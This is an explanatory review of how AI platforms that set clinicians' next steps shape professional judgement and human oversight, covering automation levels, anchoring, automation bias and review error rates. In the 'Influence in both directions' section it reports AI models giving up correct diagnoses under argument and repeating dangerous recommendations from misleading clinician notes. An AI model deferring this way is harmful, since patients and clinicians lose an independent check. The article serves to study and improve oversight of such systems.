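# Human oversight of AI decision-support platforms that direct professional work

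## What changes when the platform sets the next step?

A decision-support platform is software that helps a professional make a decision and also organises the sequence of work leading to it. Businesses and hospitals have used computers for the first purpose since the 1970s. Early medical systems applied if-then rules supplied by experts and worked only within narrow areas. Machine learning later improved the predictions, but *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) recounts that the software still only gave a risk score or recommendation.

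The newer platforms run on AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that carry out several steps towards a goal using other software. The steps may be modest. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI agents, explained*, Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, gave the examples of making a call, "teeing up an order" and writing a summary for someone to review.

Software that acts needs human oversight, which means a person monitoring, checking, correcting or stopping an automated system. In professional work, this is usually a human in the loop, who must take part or approve before the output takes effect. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) uses "human in the loop" more broadly, for oversight at any point from data collection to daily use. In a clinic or a claims office, oversight mostly means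 somebody pressing "approve", sometimes because the law requires it. The value of that approval depends on what the software has decided before the person looks. Workflow control is the power to decide which step comes next, what information appears and which options are available. This control can pass to the software even when the professional still makes the final decision.

### One patient, three kinds of software

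A 58-year-old woman, for example, sees her family doctor after a week of breathlessness. The doctor talks to her, listens to her chest and begins to suspect heart failure. The doctor is unsure which blood test would best support that suspicion, so looks it up in the software. The software displays an answer and does nothing more until the doctor asks another question.

With a diagnostic program, the same doctor takes the history and types in the findings, and the program returns "heart failure, probable". The doctor may agree or disagree, and either way works out what to do next.

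In a third clinic, the platform questioned the patient through her phone the evening before. When the doctor opens the record, it shows a summary of the patient's answers and a differential diagnosis, the ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, with heart failure first and chronic lung disease second. The platform has also queued three tests: a natriuretic peptide test (a blood test for strain on the heart), a chest X-ray and a heart ultrasound. The screen has an approve button at the bottom.

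| Who chooses | Software the doctor queries | Software that recommends a diagnosis | Platform that runs the work-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | Doctor | Doctor | Platform |
| The evidence | Doctor | Doctor, within the program's entry fields | Platform |
| The options | Doctor | Program, with the doctor free to add | Platform, with the doctor free to add |
| The order of steps | Doctor | Doctor | Platform |
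| The final decision | Doctor | Doctor | Doctor |

The bottom row never changes, so a description of these systems that mentions only the final decision leaves out most of the difference.

Suppose the woman came home from a long flight ten days ago and one of her calves is sore. Both facts make a blood clot in the lung more likely. A doctor who takes the history in person will probably ask about them, but they appear on the third doctor's screen only if the phone questionnaire covered them. If it did not, a clot is low on the list or missing, no test for one is in the queue, and everything the doctor can see is reasonable. The doctor can still ask about travel and leg pain. A questionnaire can also work better than taking the history in person, because a tired doctor can forget questions that a well-made questionnaire includes for every patient.

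### Stages and degrees of automation

In 2000, the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published the standard way of describing such differences. They divided work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and acting on it. Software can automate each stage to a different degree, so a system has four levels of automation rather than one. Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026) start from the same scheme in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, their work on AI tools for negotiators. They point out that an interface determines what is left for the user to do as well as what the system does.

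A ten-step scale describes how much of the selecting and acting the computer does. At the first step it gives no help. At the second it offers a full set of alternatives, at the third a shortlist, and at the fourth one suggestion. At the fifth it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at the sixth it goes ahead unless the person objects within a set time. From the seventh step on, it acts without waiting for the person. It informs them afterwards at the seventh step, only on request at the eighth, and only when its own rules call for it at the ninth. At the tenth it acts without regard to the person.

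Information gathering can be automated to different degrees too, and the step from highlighting to filtering deserves the most attention. Highlighting an abnormal result leaves the rest of the record in view, whereas filtering shows only what the software has selected. Automated analysis ranges from simple extrapolation, such as projecting a trend in the patient's weight, to combining many measurements into one score.

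The diagnostic program and the full platform are only one step apart on the ten-step scale. The program makes one suggestion (step four), and the platform makes one that takes effect once approved (step five). The larger change comes earlier, when the platform conducts the interview and summarizes it. The doctor did both jobs in the other two clinics.

Dinc and Ardic describe how AI agents use planning software to break a clinical goal into steps. To evaluate a patient for acute coronary syndrome (a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart), for example, the agent has to determine which tests to order, in what sequence, and how to read the results. Some agents plan different next steps for each possible result. The agent then queries the patient's record, retrieves guidelines, does calculations, checks its own output for gaps, and stores context for the next visit. Dinc and Ardic consider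 the distinction between recommending and executing critical. In their account, agents today prepare and gather information, while clinicians still make the final decisions and carry out interventions.

That line is a sensible way to prevent a machine from starting a drug by itself, but it protects judgement less than it seems to. The preparatory work includes choosing the questions, and in the case of the sore calf, the diagnosis goes wrong during that work. The article is also a viewpoint piece that proposes how agents should work, and it does not measure how clinicians behave when given a ready-made plan.

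### Limits, suggestions and initiative

The stages describe how much the software does, while two older terms describe how it shapes what the person does. Silver (1990) introduced system restrictiveness and decisional guidance as attributes of decision-support systems, and *On the Design Features of Decision Support Systems* (Silver, 2008) defines them most clearly. Restrictiveness is the way a system limits its users to a subset of the possible decision-making processes, as when a platform does not release any test until the doctor has closed every item in the summary. Guidance is the way a system enlightens, sways or directs its users as they choose among the functions it offers, as when a platform places the heart ultrasound first and marks it "recommended".

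The difference between restricting a choice and guiding it is clear on paper but less so in a busy clinic. Say the doctor can add a clot test at any time, but doing so takes a search, four clicks and a typed reason, while the three queued tests take one click together. Ma and colleagues note that even when several strategies remain open, an interface can change the mental effort each one takes and so influence which one people adopt. Silver (1991), in *Decisional Guidance for Computer-Based Decision Support*, observed that some of a user's judgements concern what to do next, and that a system may guide them deliberately or inadvertently. For example, a designer who sorts the differential alphabetically puts anaemia at the top without meaning to steer anyone.

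Seow (2011) found that people given a more restrictive decision aid were less able to identify items the aid had not prompted than people given a less restrictive one. Ma and colleagues call this an unprompted-item blind spot, and their experiment fits the pattern. They had 800 people, recruited online and mostly not professional negotiators, prepare for a humanitarian negotiation from a file of 15 documents. Some worked without AI, some with an ordinary chatbot, and some with AI tools built around a professional framework for such talks. People using the framework tools prepared more fully than those using the chatbot, but the gains were in the areas the framework represented, and coverage of the risks in a negotiating package did not improve.

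The same result is also the best argument for letting software structure the work. A chatbot leaves control of the workflow almost entirely to the user, who has to recognise what the task needs, ask for it in usable terms and judge the reply. Many people do this badly. A good framework, like a good intake questionnaire, includes questions they would not have thought of.

In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the software can start the next step, so designers must decide when the software should. Horvitz addressed this problem in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* in the 1990s, using LookOut, a Microsoft program that read an incoming email and could open the calendar or draft an appointment. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this help, using a classifier that its developers had trained on about 1,000 messages. It then waited, asked the user,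 or went ahead, depending on that probability and on the benefits and drawbacks of each choice.

Suppose the user wants an action with probability *p*. Compared with waiting, acting brings a benefit *b* if the user wants the action and a harm *c* if the user does not. Acting is better on average when *p* × *b* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *c*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *c* / (*b* + *c*). This threshold is one half if the harm equals the benefit, and one tenth if the harm is a ninth of the benefit.

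For the breathless patient, a designer who considers an unnecessary blood test trivial and a missing one serious will give the platform a low threshold, and the doctor will nearly always find a full queue of tests. Whoever sets *b* and *c* therefore decides how often the doctor starts without suggested tests. The formula counts what the action is worth to the user but omits the harm a queue of tests may do by changing what the user goes on to think. Horvitz did build in some protection. Users could easily dismiss the service, and when LookOut could not confidently identify a date, it showed a whole week of the calendar and let them choose. A diagnostic platform could similarly show several plausible diagnoses when the evidence does not favour one.

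### Who leads the process

Whether the doctor or the platform has the initiative at a given moment is a narrower question than which of them runs the process. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* that people use "human in the loop" for two opposite arrangements. In one, the AI drives the decision and people correct it, as when a video recommender adjusts to feedback. In the other, a person runs the process and the AI assists. In their example of the second, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a knee injury, the software flags that the patient has diabetes, and the physician either explains that acute pain comes first or changes the prescription. They call this arrangement "AI in the loop" and would reserve "human in the loop" for the first.

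Ordinary usage is looser than that, and "AI-led" and "human-led" describe the distinction well enough. Natarajan and colleagues offer a test: a process is human-led if it would exist without the AI. They argue that accuracy may be enough to judge an AI-led system, but that in a human-led one the AI is an intervention in somebody's work and should be judged by its effect on that person and on outcomes such as the patient's health.

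Natarajan and colleagues class treatment planning as human-led when a physician selects and tailors the final plan from candidates that the AI has generated. By that standard, the doctor who clicks approve in the third clinic leads, even though the platform wrote the candidates and chose the evidence for them. The classification depends on who holds final authority, which was the same in all three clinics, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The paper's observation that human-led and AI-led work are nested is more helpful here. The intake interview is an AI-led task, which the doctor at most corrects, within a consultation that the doctor still leads.

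Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, describe how systems often begin as assistants to a person in full control, and how authority shifts towards the agent once it can execute actions. Human involvement then stops being continuous, and the system's rules determine when a person is brought in. The trigger might be a large sum of money, low model confidence or a rule that requires a signature. The person may approve or reject an action, supply context or corrections, monitor the system, or audit it later.

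Cheng and Cheng also suggest that an organisation can use the record of human responses to decide when to loosen control. If people repeatedly approve similar actions, those actions may be safe to automate, while frequent overrides (decisions to reject or change what the platform proposed) may call for tighter constraints. Repeated approvals support automation only if the reviewers checked the actions. A reviewer who clicks through everything produces the same record as one who examined every case and found it sound, so an organisation could remove human review on the basis of approvals that involved no checking.

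### Platforms at work

American hospitals already use agents that start work without a clinician's request. Epic, a large maker of electronic health records, is building them into its product. Becker's Hospital Review quotes the company's director of AI, Sean McGunigal, on one such agent, which goes through a patient's chart, finds overdue vaccinations and can send the patient a message suggesting an appointment. The agent carries out all four stages (gathering, analysing, selecting and acting), though the action is mild and the patient can ignore it.

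Some platforms go further and complete the step themselves. MUSC Health, a health system in Charleston, South Carolina, deployed agents from the company Notable that completed 40% of its prior authorisations with no human involvement. Prior authorisation is the procedure by which an American insurer agrees to a treatment before the patient receives it, and it takes up a lot of staff time. The agents took about a minute to do work that often took a person about half an hour. MUSC Health also uses Notable's agents for reminders, check-ins and notices of overdue care, and through them it scheduled and completed more than 2,000 mammograms. Becker's Hospital Review reports these figures for volume and speed but gives no error rate. Because no person approves the 40%, oversight of those cases has to happen in the rules that select them or in a check afterwards.

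In software engineering, a person usually starts the work by giving a goal to a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes how such products connect a language model to the code repository, the command line, the testing environment and background processes. The agent can therefore act, observe the result and adjust its next step without a new request each time. The programmer sets the goal, but the agent decides much of the order of the work. With Epic's agent, by contrast, the software raises the matter first and a person learns of it later.

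### Automation bias

All of these arrangements rely on a person to notice when the software is wrong. Automation bias, the well-documented tendency to follow an automated proposal, or to miss what it omits, despite evidence against it, makes that harder. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, cites the formal definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

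Two kinds of error result. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, defines a commission error as following an automated directive without checking it against other information, or despite contrary signs. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. The breathless patient's doctor could make either error. Her record might contain a normal natriuretic peptide result from that morning, which makes heart failure unlikely. Approving the platform's heart-failure plan anyway would be a commission error. If the platform never raised the possibility of a clot and the doctor did not think of it despite her sore calf, that would be an omission error.

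An omission error looks much like ordinary inattention, so Skitka tested whether the aid itself was responsible. Eighty undergraduates did a simulated flying task in which they had to respond to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half had a monitoring aid that announced all but six of the events. They missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students watching the same instruments without the aid missed 0.18. The aid made its users worse at catching the events it failed to announce, but it still improved their overall performance. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against about 84 for the others, even though they often followed the aid when it contradicted gauges they knew to be accurate.

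Students at a simulator have little at stake, but the two errors also occur in medical work. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports both, from an experiment in which prescribing software gave false alerts or failed to give necessary ones. Skitka's students could also see every gauge on the screen, so they could tell at a glance when the aid was wrong. The doctor in the third clinic may not have that advantage, because a platform that filters the record or conducts the interview itself can leave the doctor to search for the fact that contradicts it.

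## How do the order and form of AI proposals affect professional judgement?

A platform can steer a decision long before anyone reviews it. In the breathless woman's case, the summary, the list of diagnoses and the queue of tests each reflect an earlier choice by the software or its designers, and each makes some decisions easier to reach than others.

### From the questionnaire to the approve button

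The platform starts by selecting the evidence, first through the questionnaire and then through the summary. Even if the woman typed that one leg was aching, software that condenses twenty answers into five lines may well leave that out.

The platform also names the options. If it lists heart failure and chronic lung disease, a doctor would naturally try to decide between them, and can do that carefully without asking whether the list is complete. Labels can affect judgement too. "Confirm heart failure" and "rule out heart failure" can describe the same blood test, but "rule out" leaves more room for another diagnosis if the result is normal.

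The platform proposes a diagnosis before the doctor has formed a view, which can cause anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one receives. A doctor who has just read "heart failure" will tend to start from that diagnosis and adjust. If the sore calf comes up at all, the doctor can easily attribute it to heart failure, which makes legs swell.

Researchers often measure this pull as the weight of advice:

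weight = (final estimate − own first estimate) / (advice − own first estimate)

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. They modelled each final answer as a weighted average of the expert's first estimate and the AI's. For example, an expert who first estimated 30%, saw an AI estimate of 50% and settled on 40% would have given the two equal weight. The study found that the AI's estimate had nearly as much weight as the expert's own, and that it had more when time was short.

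Averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is usually sensible, so a weight near one half is not in itself a mistake. The experts also did better overall with the AI than without it. The harm comes when people give a bad estimate the same weight as a good one. Averaging also doesn't work for diagnoses, because there is no halfway point between heart failure and a clot in the lung. A doctor anchored on heart failure may not consider the clot at all.

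The first proposal can even reach the doctor through the patient. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a month-long randomised field experiment in a large public hospital in China, covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits, in which some patients could consult a chatbot before seeing the physician. Access to the chatbot shifted subsequent decisions in the direction of its advice. A patient who has read that she may have heart failure will probably mention it at the start of the consultation.

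The default, which is what happens if the person changes nothing, also affects judgement. The platform has already ticked all three tests, so a doctor who presses approve orders a heart ultrasound without separately deciding that the woman needs one. If the boxes were empty, the doctor would have to choose each test. A busy doctor may also take the ticks as advice, reasonably assuming that somebody had a reason for them.

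*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) scores AI systems partly on how they rank diagnoses, because a diagnosis further down the list takes the clinician more mental effort to consider. The platform may also rank the patients. A stable woman with probable heart failure might come eleventh in the morning's queue, whereas a suspected clot would have put her near the top. If she does have a clot, the wrong diagnosis would delay its own correction by making her wait longer to see a doctor.

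Finally, the platform can make rejecting a proposal take more work than accepting it, as with the clot test that needs a search and a typed reason. A doctor who is convinced that the plan is wrong will do the extra work, but one with only a faint doubt, who would have added the test if it took one click, may let it go. Typed reasons let the hospital learn from overrides, which is a decent argument for asking for them, but the same argument would justify occasionally asking doctors why they approved a plan.

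The experiments below varied who proposed first, how many options people saw and how the software organised the analysis. None varied the default, the patient's place in a queue or the effort of rejecting a proposal, so their effects can only be inferred from what is known about effort in general.

### One recommendation or several

If a single proposal anchors people, offering several might reduce the effect. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on 228 American critical care physicians in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and physicians treating it decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The AI system found similar past patients, estimated the death rate under each of twelve treatment plans and ranked the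 plans.

Each physician chose treatments for four to six written cases, one of which came without advice. For the others, each physician saw advice in only one format: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand, and the researchers counted how often physicians chose a top-rated treatment. The researchers had deliberately picked complicated cases, and the AI did badly on them.

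| Advice | Physicians chose a top-rated treatment | Expected result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did best with a single recommendation, but its advantage was statistically reliable only over showing them options to avoid. No format differed reliably from having no advice. Still, the physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself.

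Physicians managed this largely by adapting the recommendation, often choosing a neighbouring plan one step away on either fluids or vasopressors. They did so more when the recommendation was poor than when it was good. Physicians with several options to consider were more likely to take one straight from the list, and the quality of the list made no detectable difference. When the AI gave poor advice about which plans to avoid, physicians chose those plans in 4.1% of decisions, compared with 15.5% without AI, even though some of the plans were good.

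Sivaraman and colleagues think the simpler format let physicians focus more on the patient. Some comments fit that explanation. One physician who was shown several options wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." But only seven participants said the AI had made them think harder about a case, five of them in the single-recommendation group, so this part of the account is tentative.

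The result also depends on the kind of decision. A physician can improve a poor fluid dose by adjusting it slightly, but no slight adjustment turns "heart failure" into a blood clot. A longer list could help the breathless woman's doctor simply by including the missing diagnosis.

### Who goes first

Another way to protect doctors from anchoring is to ask for their opinion before showing them the AI's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this order with the reverse in sessions between December 2024 and January 2025. Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4.

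In the AI-first group, physicians could read the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. In the clinician-first group, they answered using ordinary references, pasted the case and their answers into the AI, and then revised or kept their answers. Both groups could see a synthesis in which the AI compared the physician's opinion with its own and criticised each diagnosis.

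The AI-first physicians scored 85% on average. The clinician-first physicians scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% afterwards. The final three-point gap could easily be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which a patient would notice most, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a gap less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.026).

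The trial does not support the idea that physicians are more accurate when they assess a case before consulting the AI. This makes sense because the AI scored close to 90% on its own, so physicians who leaned towards its answer were usually moving towards the right one. Anchoring does harm when the AI's answer is wrong, and average scores mostly hide those cases. Some appeared in the clinician-first group, where scores for diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after physicians consulted the AI and rose in 52.

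Diagnosing a case before seeing the AI's output may not keep a doctor's judgement separate from the AI's either. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, studied this with PULSE, an AI agent that drafts possible diagnoses, searches the medical literature and then revises its answer. Doctors used PULSE to help diagnose 82 difficult endocrinology cases. Five junior specialists used it serially, diagnosing every case alone and then again after reading its output. Three other junior specialists and three residents used it concurrently, seeing its output alongside each case from the start.

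Serial users were about as accurate as specialists who used PULSE concurrently. The serial users' leading diagnosis was right in 48% to 56% of cases, depending on the person, compared with 45% to 60% for the concurrent users. But the serial users' results matched PULSE's much more closely, with a correlation of 0.72 to 0.88, compared with 0.29 to 0.60 for the concurrent users. The concurrent users did better than PULSE on more cases than the serial users did, and also did worse than it on more cases.

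People who formed their own opinion before seeing PULSE's answer agreed with it more closely than those who saw it from the start, which is the opposite of what anchoring would predict. One possible reason is that for a specialist returning to a familiar case, only PULSE's answer is new, so the main decision is whether to switch to it, while someone reading the case and the answer together can use the answer as one source among several. The groups were tiny, though, and contained different people, so individual habits could explain much of the difference. Still, the comparison undermines the assumption that a doctor who commits to an opinion first will hold on to it.

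### Influence in both directions

When the doctor answers first, the AI may repeat the doctor's answers. Everett's team noticed this in their transcripts. They had instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but it received the case and those answers together. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it received them and 3% of the time when it did not. The next steps overlapped completely 52% of the time when the AI received the doctor's answers and 24% of the time when it did not.

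This is a problem for anyone who wants a second opinion. Suppose the breathless woman's doctor types in "probable heart failure", asks the AI for its own assessment and gets heart failure at the top of the list. The doctor will feel more confident, but the AI may only have repeated the doctor's suggestion with better reasons.

Lopez and colleagues measured the effect on a larger scale, using 61 published case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 configurations of eight AI models. Each model first diagnosed the case alone, then received it again with a clinician's notes and an instruction to do its own analysis. Expert notes contained the right diagnosis and sensible next steps. Misleading notes left out the right diagnosis and recommended steps, some of them dangerous, that a less experienced clinician might plausibly suggest.

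Expert notes raised the rate at which the models listed the right diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, while misleading notes lowered it by 5.4 points. These figures favour the AI less than they appear to, because the expert notes contained the answer and a model could improve by copying it. Lopez and colleagues could not separate copying from better reasoning.

The effect of misleading notes varied widely between models. GPT-4o, released in 2024, lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. Of the misleading recommendations that clinicians had rated as risking severe harm, GPT-4o repeated 90% at least once over multiple runs, compared with 31% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting. GPT-5 also became harder to mislead when it reasoned for longer. Current models may therefore borrow less heavily than the GPT-4 system in Everett's trial did.

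However, models that resist pressure to abandon a right answer can also resist correction. In another test, the researchers argued with the models, sometimes for the right diagnosis and sometimes for a plausible wrong one. When GPT-4o was wrong, it always switched to the right diagnosis, but when it was right, it switched to the wrong one 97% of the time. The versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering gave up a right answer only 6% to 7% of the time, but when they were wrong, they accepted a correction only about a quarter of the time. Doctors therefore learn rather little about who is right from whether one of these models agrees with them.

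Suppose the doctor and the AI each miss the clot in 20% of cases like this one. If their errors are independent, both miss it in 0.2 × 0.2, or 4% of cases. If whoever judges second copies the first half the time and judges independently the rest of the time, both miss it in 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 12% of cases. If the second always copies the first, both miss it in 20% of cases, so the second opinion catches none of the first's misses.

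Whether the AI or the doctor goes first, one can still copy the other. If the AI goes first, the doctor has its answer in mind, and if the doctor goes first and shares the answer, the AI has it as input. Even an AI that never received the doctor's notes can move the doctor's final decision closer to its own, as PULSE seems to have done. To get two independent opinions, the platform has to be built so that each side records its opinion before seeing the other's. A hospital may decide it doesn't need independent opinions. If the AI is much more accurate than the doctor on some kind of case, a doctor who mostly follows it may serve patients better than one who reasons alone, as long as somebody can still find the cases it gets wrong.

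### A finished analysis or one built up in steps

In both orders, each side delivers a finished opinion. The software can instead let the user build the analysis piece by piece. Ma and colleagues compared the two approaches in their humanitarian negotiation experiment. The 800 participants prepared to represent a fictional aid organisation that wanted to bring food into a refugee camp. The local commander controlled access and wanted, among other things, rations for his militia. Participants had 15 minutes for a case file of about 7,000 words, with some conflicting claims.

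One version of the framework tool gave participants an analysis that the AI had already filled in under the framework's headings. In the other version, the same headings started empty, and the AI filled them in as participants asked questions. A third group had a chatbot, and a fourth had no AI. Participants then lost access to the documents and answered written questions using the notes, chats or analysis they had kept. An AI model scored the answers against a list of points that experienced negotiators had said a good answer should contain.

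| | No AI | Chatbot | Filled in beforehand | Built up by the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average coverage of the listed points | 26.5% | 28.8% | 29.8% | 33.0% |
| Coverage of risks in the proposed deal | 34.5% | 33.9% | 33.7% | 36.9% |
| Effort of preparing (1–7) | 6.39 | 6.35 | 6.55 | 6.17 |
| Sense of control (1–7) | 5.04 | 5.11 | 5.12 | 5.11 |
| Sense that the work was their own (1–7) | 5.91 | 5.52 | 5.23 | 5.10 |

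AI support raised coverage by about 3.7 points, and the two framework versions together added another 2.4 over the chatbot. These gains were small and coverage was low, with no group covering more than a third of the points on average. Users who built up the analysis themselves seemed to cover more than those given a ready-made one, but the difference may be due to chance. Building it up did take less effort. Getting a complete analysis at the start gave people more to read.

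The larger difference was in what people asked the AI to do. Among those who used the chatbot, 79% asked it to summarise or explain the documents, and 23% asked it to analyse the commander's position. Among those who built up the analysis, 58% asked about the commander's position and 62% asked the AI to compare the two sides. Among those given the ready-made analysis, those figures were 19% and 22%, and more than a third never used the assistant. A finished analysis seems to lead people to read it without exploring further.

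Users asked the AI to check or defend a claim in only 72 of 2,992 messages (2.4%), and these came from about one assistant user in nine. People may have done more checking than this count shows, because claims in the framework versions linked to their source documents, which people could open without asking the AI. Even so, the built-up version made its users more active without making them sceptical.

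People felt equally in control in all four groups, including the one in which the AI had written the analysis before they arrived, but their feeling that the work was their own fell. This matters for anyone who plans to evaluate a platform by surveying its users, because a doctor may likewise report being fully in charge of a consultation whose questions, options and tests all came from the platform.

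Ma's team did not specifically recruit professionals, and almost half of the participants had no negotiation experience, so professionals might behave differently. The comparison between groups is also weaker because more than half of those who entered the study left or failed to meet its criteria, at rates that differed between the groups. People with more negotiation experience prepared better when they worked without AI, but experience made no detectable difference in any of the AI groups, which hints at what might happen with experts.

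### What a list leaves out

The framework in the negotiation experiment had no heading for the risks of a deal, which may explain why coverage of those risks did not reliably improve. That would fit the blind spot in Seow's work. But the result doesn't show that the framework made people worse at spotting risks, because people who used it covered them about as well as people without AI.

*Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) tested how a list affects diagnosis when it contains the right answer and when it omits it. In the experiment, 90 medical students in Berlin each diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath. Some students received an alphabetical list of 17 possible diagnoses, which they knew might be incomplete. For each of these students, the list contained the right answer for three of the patients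 and omitted it for the other three.

When the list contained the right diagnosis, students got 75% of cases right, compared with 49% for students with no list. When the list omitted the right diagnosis, students got 43% right, but the drop from 49% could well be due to chance.

It is more worrying that a list without the correct diagnosis made students more confident without making them right more often, because a doctor who feels sure has less reason to keep looking. On a scale from 10 to 100, students rated their confidence at 59 on average without a list, 68 with a list that lacked the answer, and 73 with one that contained it.

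The same experiment is good evidence for giving people a list of alternatives. Another group of students had no list but wrote down and ranked every diagnosis they considered. They got 53% right, not reliably better than students who only gave a final answer. Showing students the alternatives helped much more than asking them to think of their own. Apparently the right diagnosis had not occurred to them, a problem that a list can fix.

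Other research on checklists has mostly found similar results. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a systematic review, found four studies of them. Three reported benefits, including one in emergency care that attributed the improvement to the extra diagnoses on the list, and the fourth found no difference from usual care. Doctors can also use a checklist after they have reached a conclusion. According to *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help*, earlier experiments found that clinicians made fewer errors in reading heart tracings and examining heart valves when they used a checklist to verify their conclusions, and that both novices and experts benefited.

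Unlike a paper checklist, a platform can determine both which diagnoses a doctor considers and what evidence the doctor sees. The Berlin students could order any of 30 tests with a click, and they ordered about 22 to 24 whether or not they had a list, so a student whose list omitted the right diagnosis could still see the evidence for it. The breathless woman's doctor in the third clinic may have neither the diagnosis nor the facts that would suggest it, because the same software determined both. Omitting the right diagnosis could therefore do more harm there than in Berlin, though Kämmer's team did not test an aid that controlled the evidence as well as the list. By the same reasoning, a platform that includes clots would do more good than a paper checklist, because it would also include a question about the flight.

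## How often do professionals catch the platform's mistakes?

The doctor in the third clinic can still reject the platform's plan, but the approve button is useful only if the doctor rejects plans that are wrong. Two rates determine whether this kind of review is worth having. The catch rate is the share of the platform's wrong proposals that the reviewer corrects. The wrong-override rate is the share of the platform's correct proposals that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones.

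### When review adds errors

Suppose a platform makes 1,000 proposals and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer with a catch rate of 60% corrects 30 of the 50 and misses 20. If the reviewer also has a wrong-override rate of 4%, they replace 38 of the 950 right proposals with wrong ones. That leaves 58 errors, eight more than with no review. If the wrong-override rate were 2%, the reviewer would spoil only 19 right proposals, leaving 39 errors, 11 fewer than with no review.

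| Catch rate | Wrong-override rate | Wrong proposals missed | Right proposals spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | – | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 60% | 4% | 20 | 38 | 58 |
| 60% | 2% | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| 90% | 2.4% | 5 | 23 | 28 |

A catch rate of 60% is a fair assumption. In Skitka's study, students using a monitoring aid responded to about 59% of the events it failed to announce.

In general, let *e* be the platform's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *w* the wrong-override rate. The share of errors after review is *e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *w*, and this is lower than *e* when

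*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

If the platform gets 5% of proposals wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of those errors, review corrects 3% of all proposals. Review therefore reduces total errors only if the reviewer wrongly overrides less than about 3.2% of the correct proposals. This condition gets harder to meet as the platform improves. If only 10 of the 1,000 proposals were wrong, the reviewer who wrongly overrides 2% of correct proposals would fix six errors and introduce about 20, more than doubling the total.

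The number of overrides is a poor measure of how well review is working. The reviewers in the second and fourth rows of the table each rejected 68 proposals, but one left twice as many errors as the other.

The calculation assumes that every proposal is either right or wrong, that a reviewer who rejects a wrong proposal replaces it with a right one, and that both rates are the same for easy and hard cases. The first assumption does not fit every decision. In Sivaraman's sepsis experiment, for example, a treatment plan could be better than the AI's without being the best one. The calculation also leaves out the time reviewers spend.

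The most doubtful assumption is that all errors do equal harm. If the platform misses a clot in the breathless woman, she may die, whereas if a doctor wrongly adds a clot test, the harm is mostly some lost time and worry. If each corrected error prevents ten times as much harm as each wrong override causes, the reviewer with the 4% rate prevents 300 units of harm and causes 38, so the review is well worth having even though it increases the number of errors. Review can also do net harm while reducing the number of errors, for example if reviewers tend to correct trivial slips and wrongly override the platform on serious matters.

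### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

An older experiment measured both rates in the same people. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

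| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Implied errors in 40 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 15.3 |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 14.3 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 11.5 |

The last column applies the two percentages to the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Someone who accepted every suggestion without looking at the images would have made 12 errors. The two less experienced groups made more errors than that, and the very experienced radiologists made half an error fewer per 40 suggestions.

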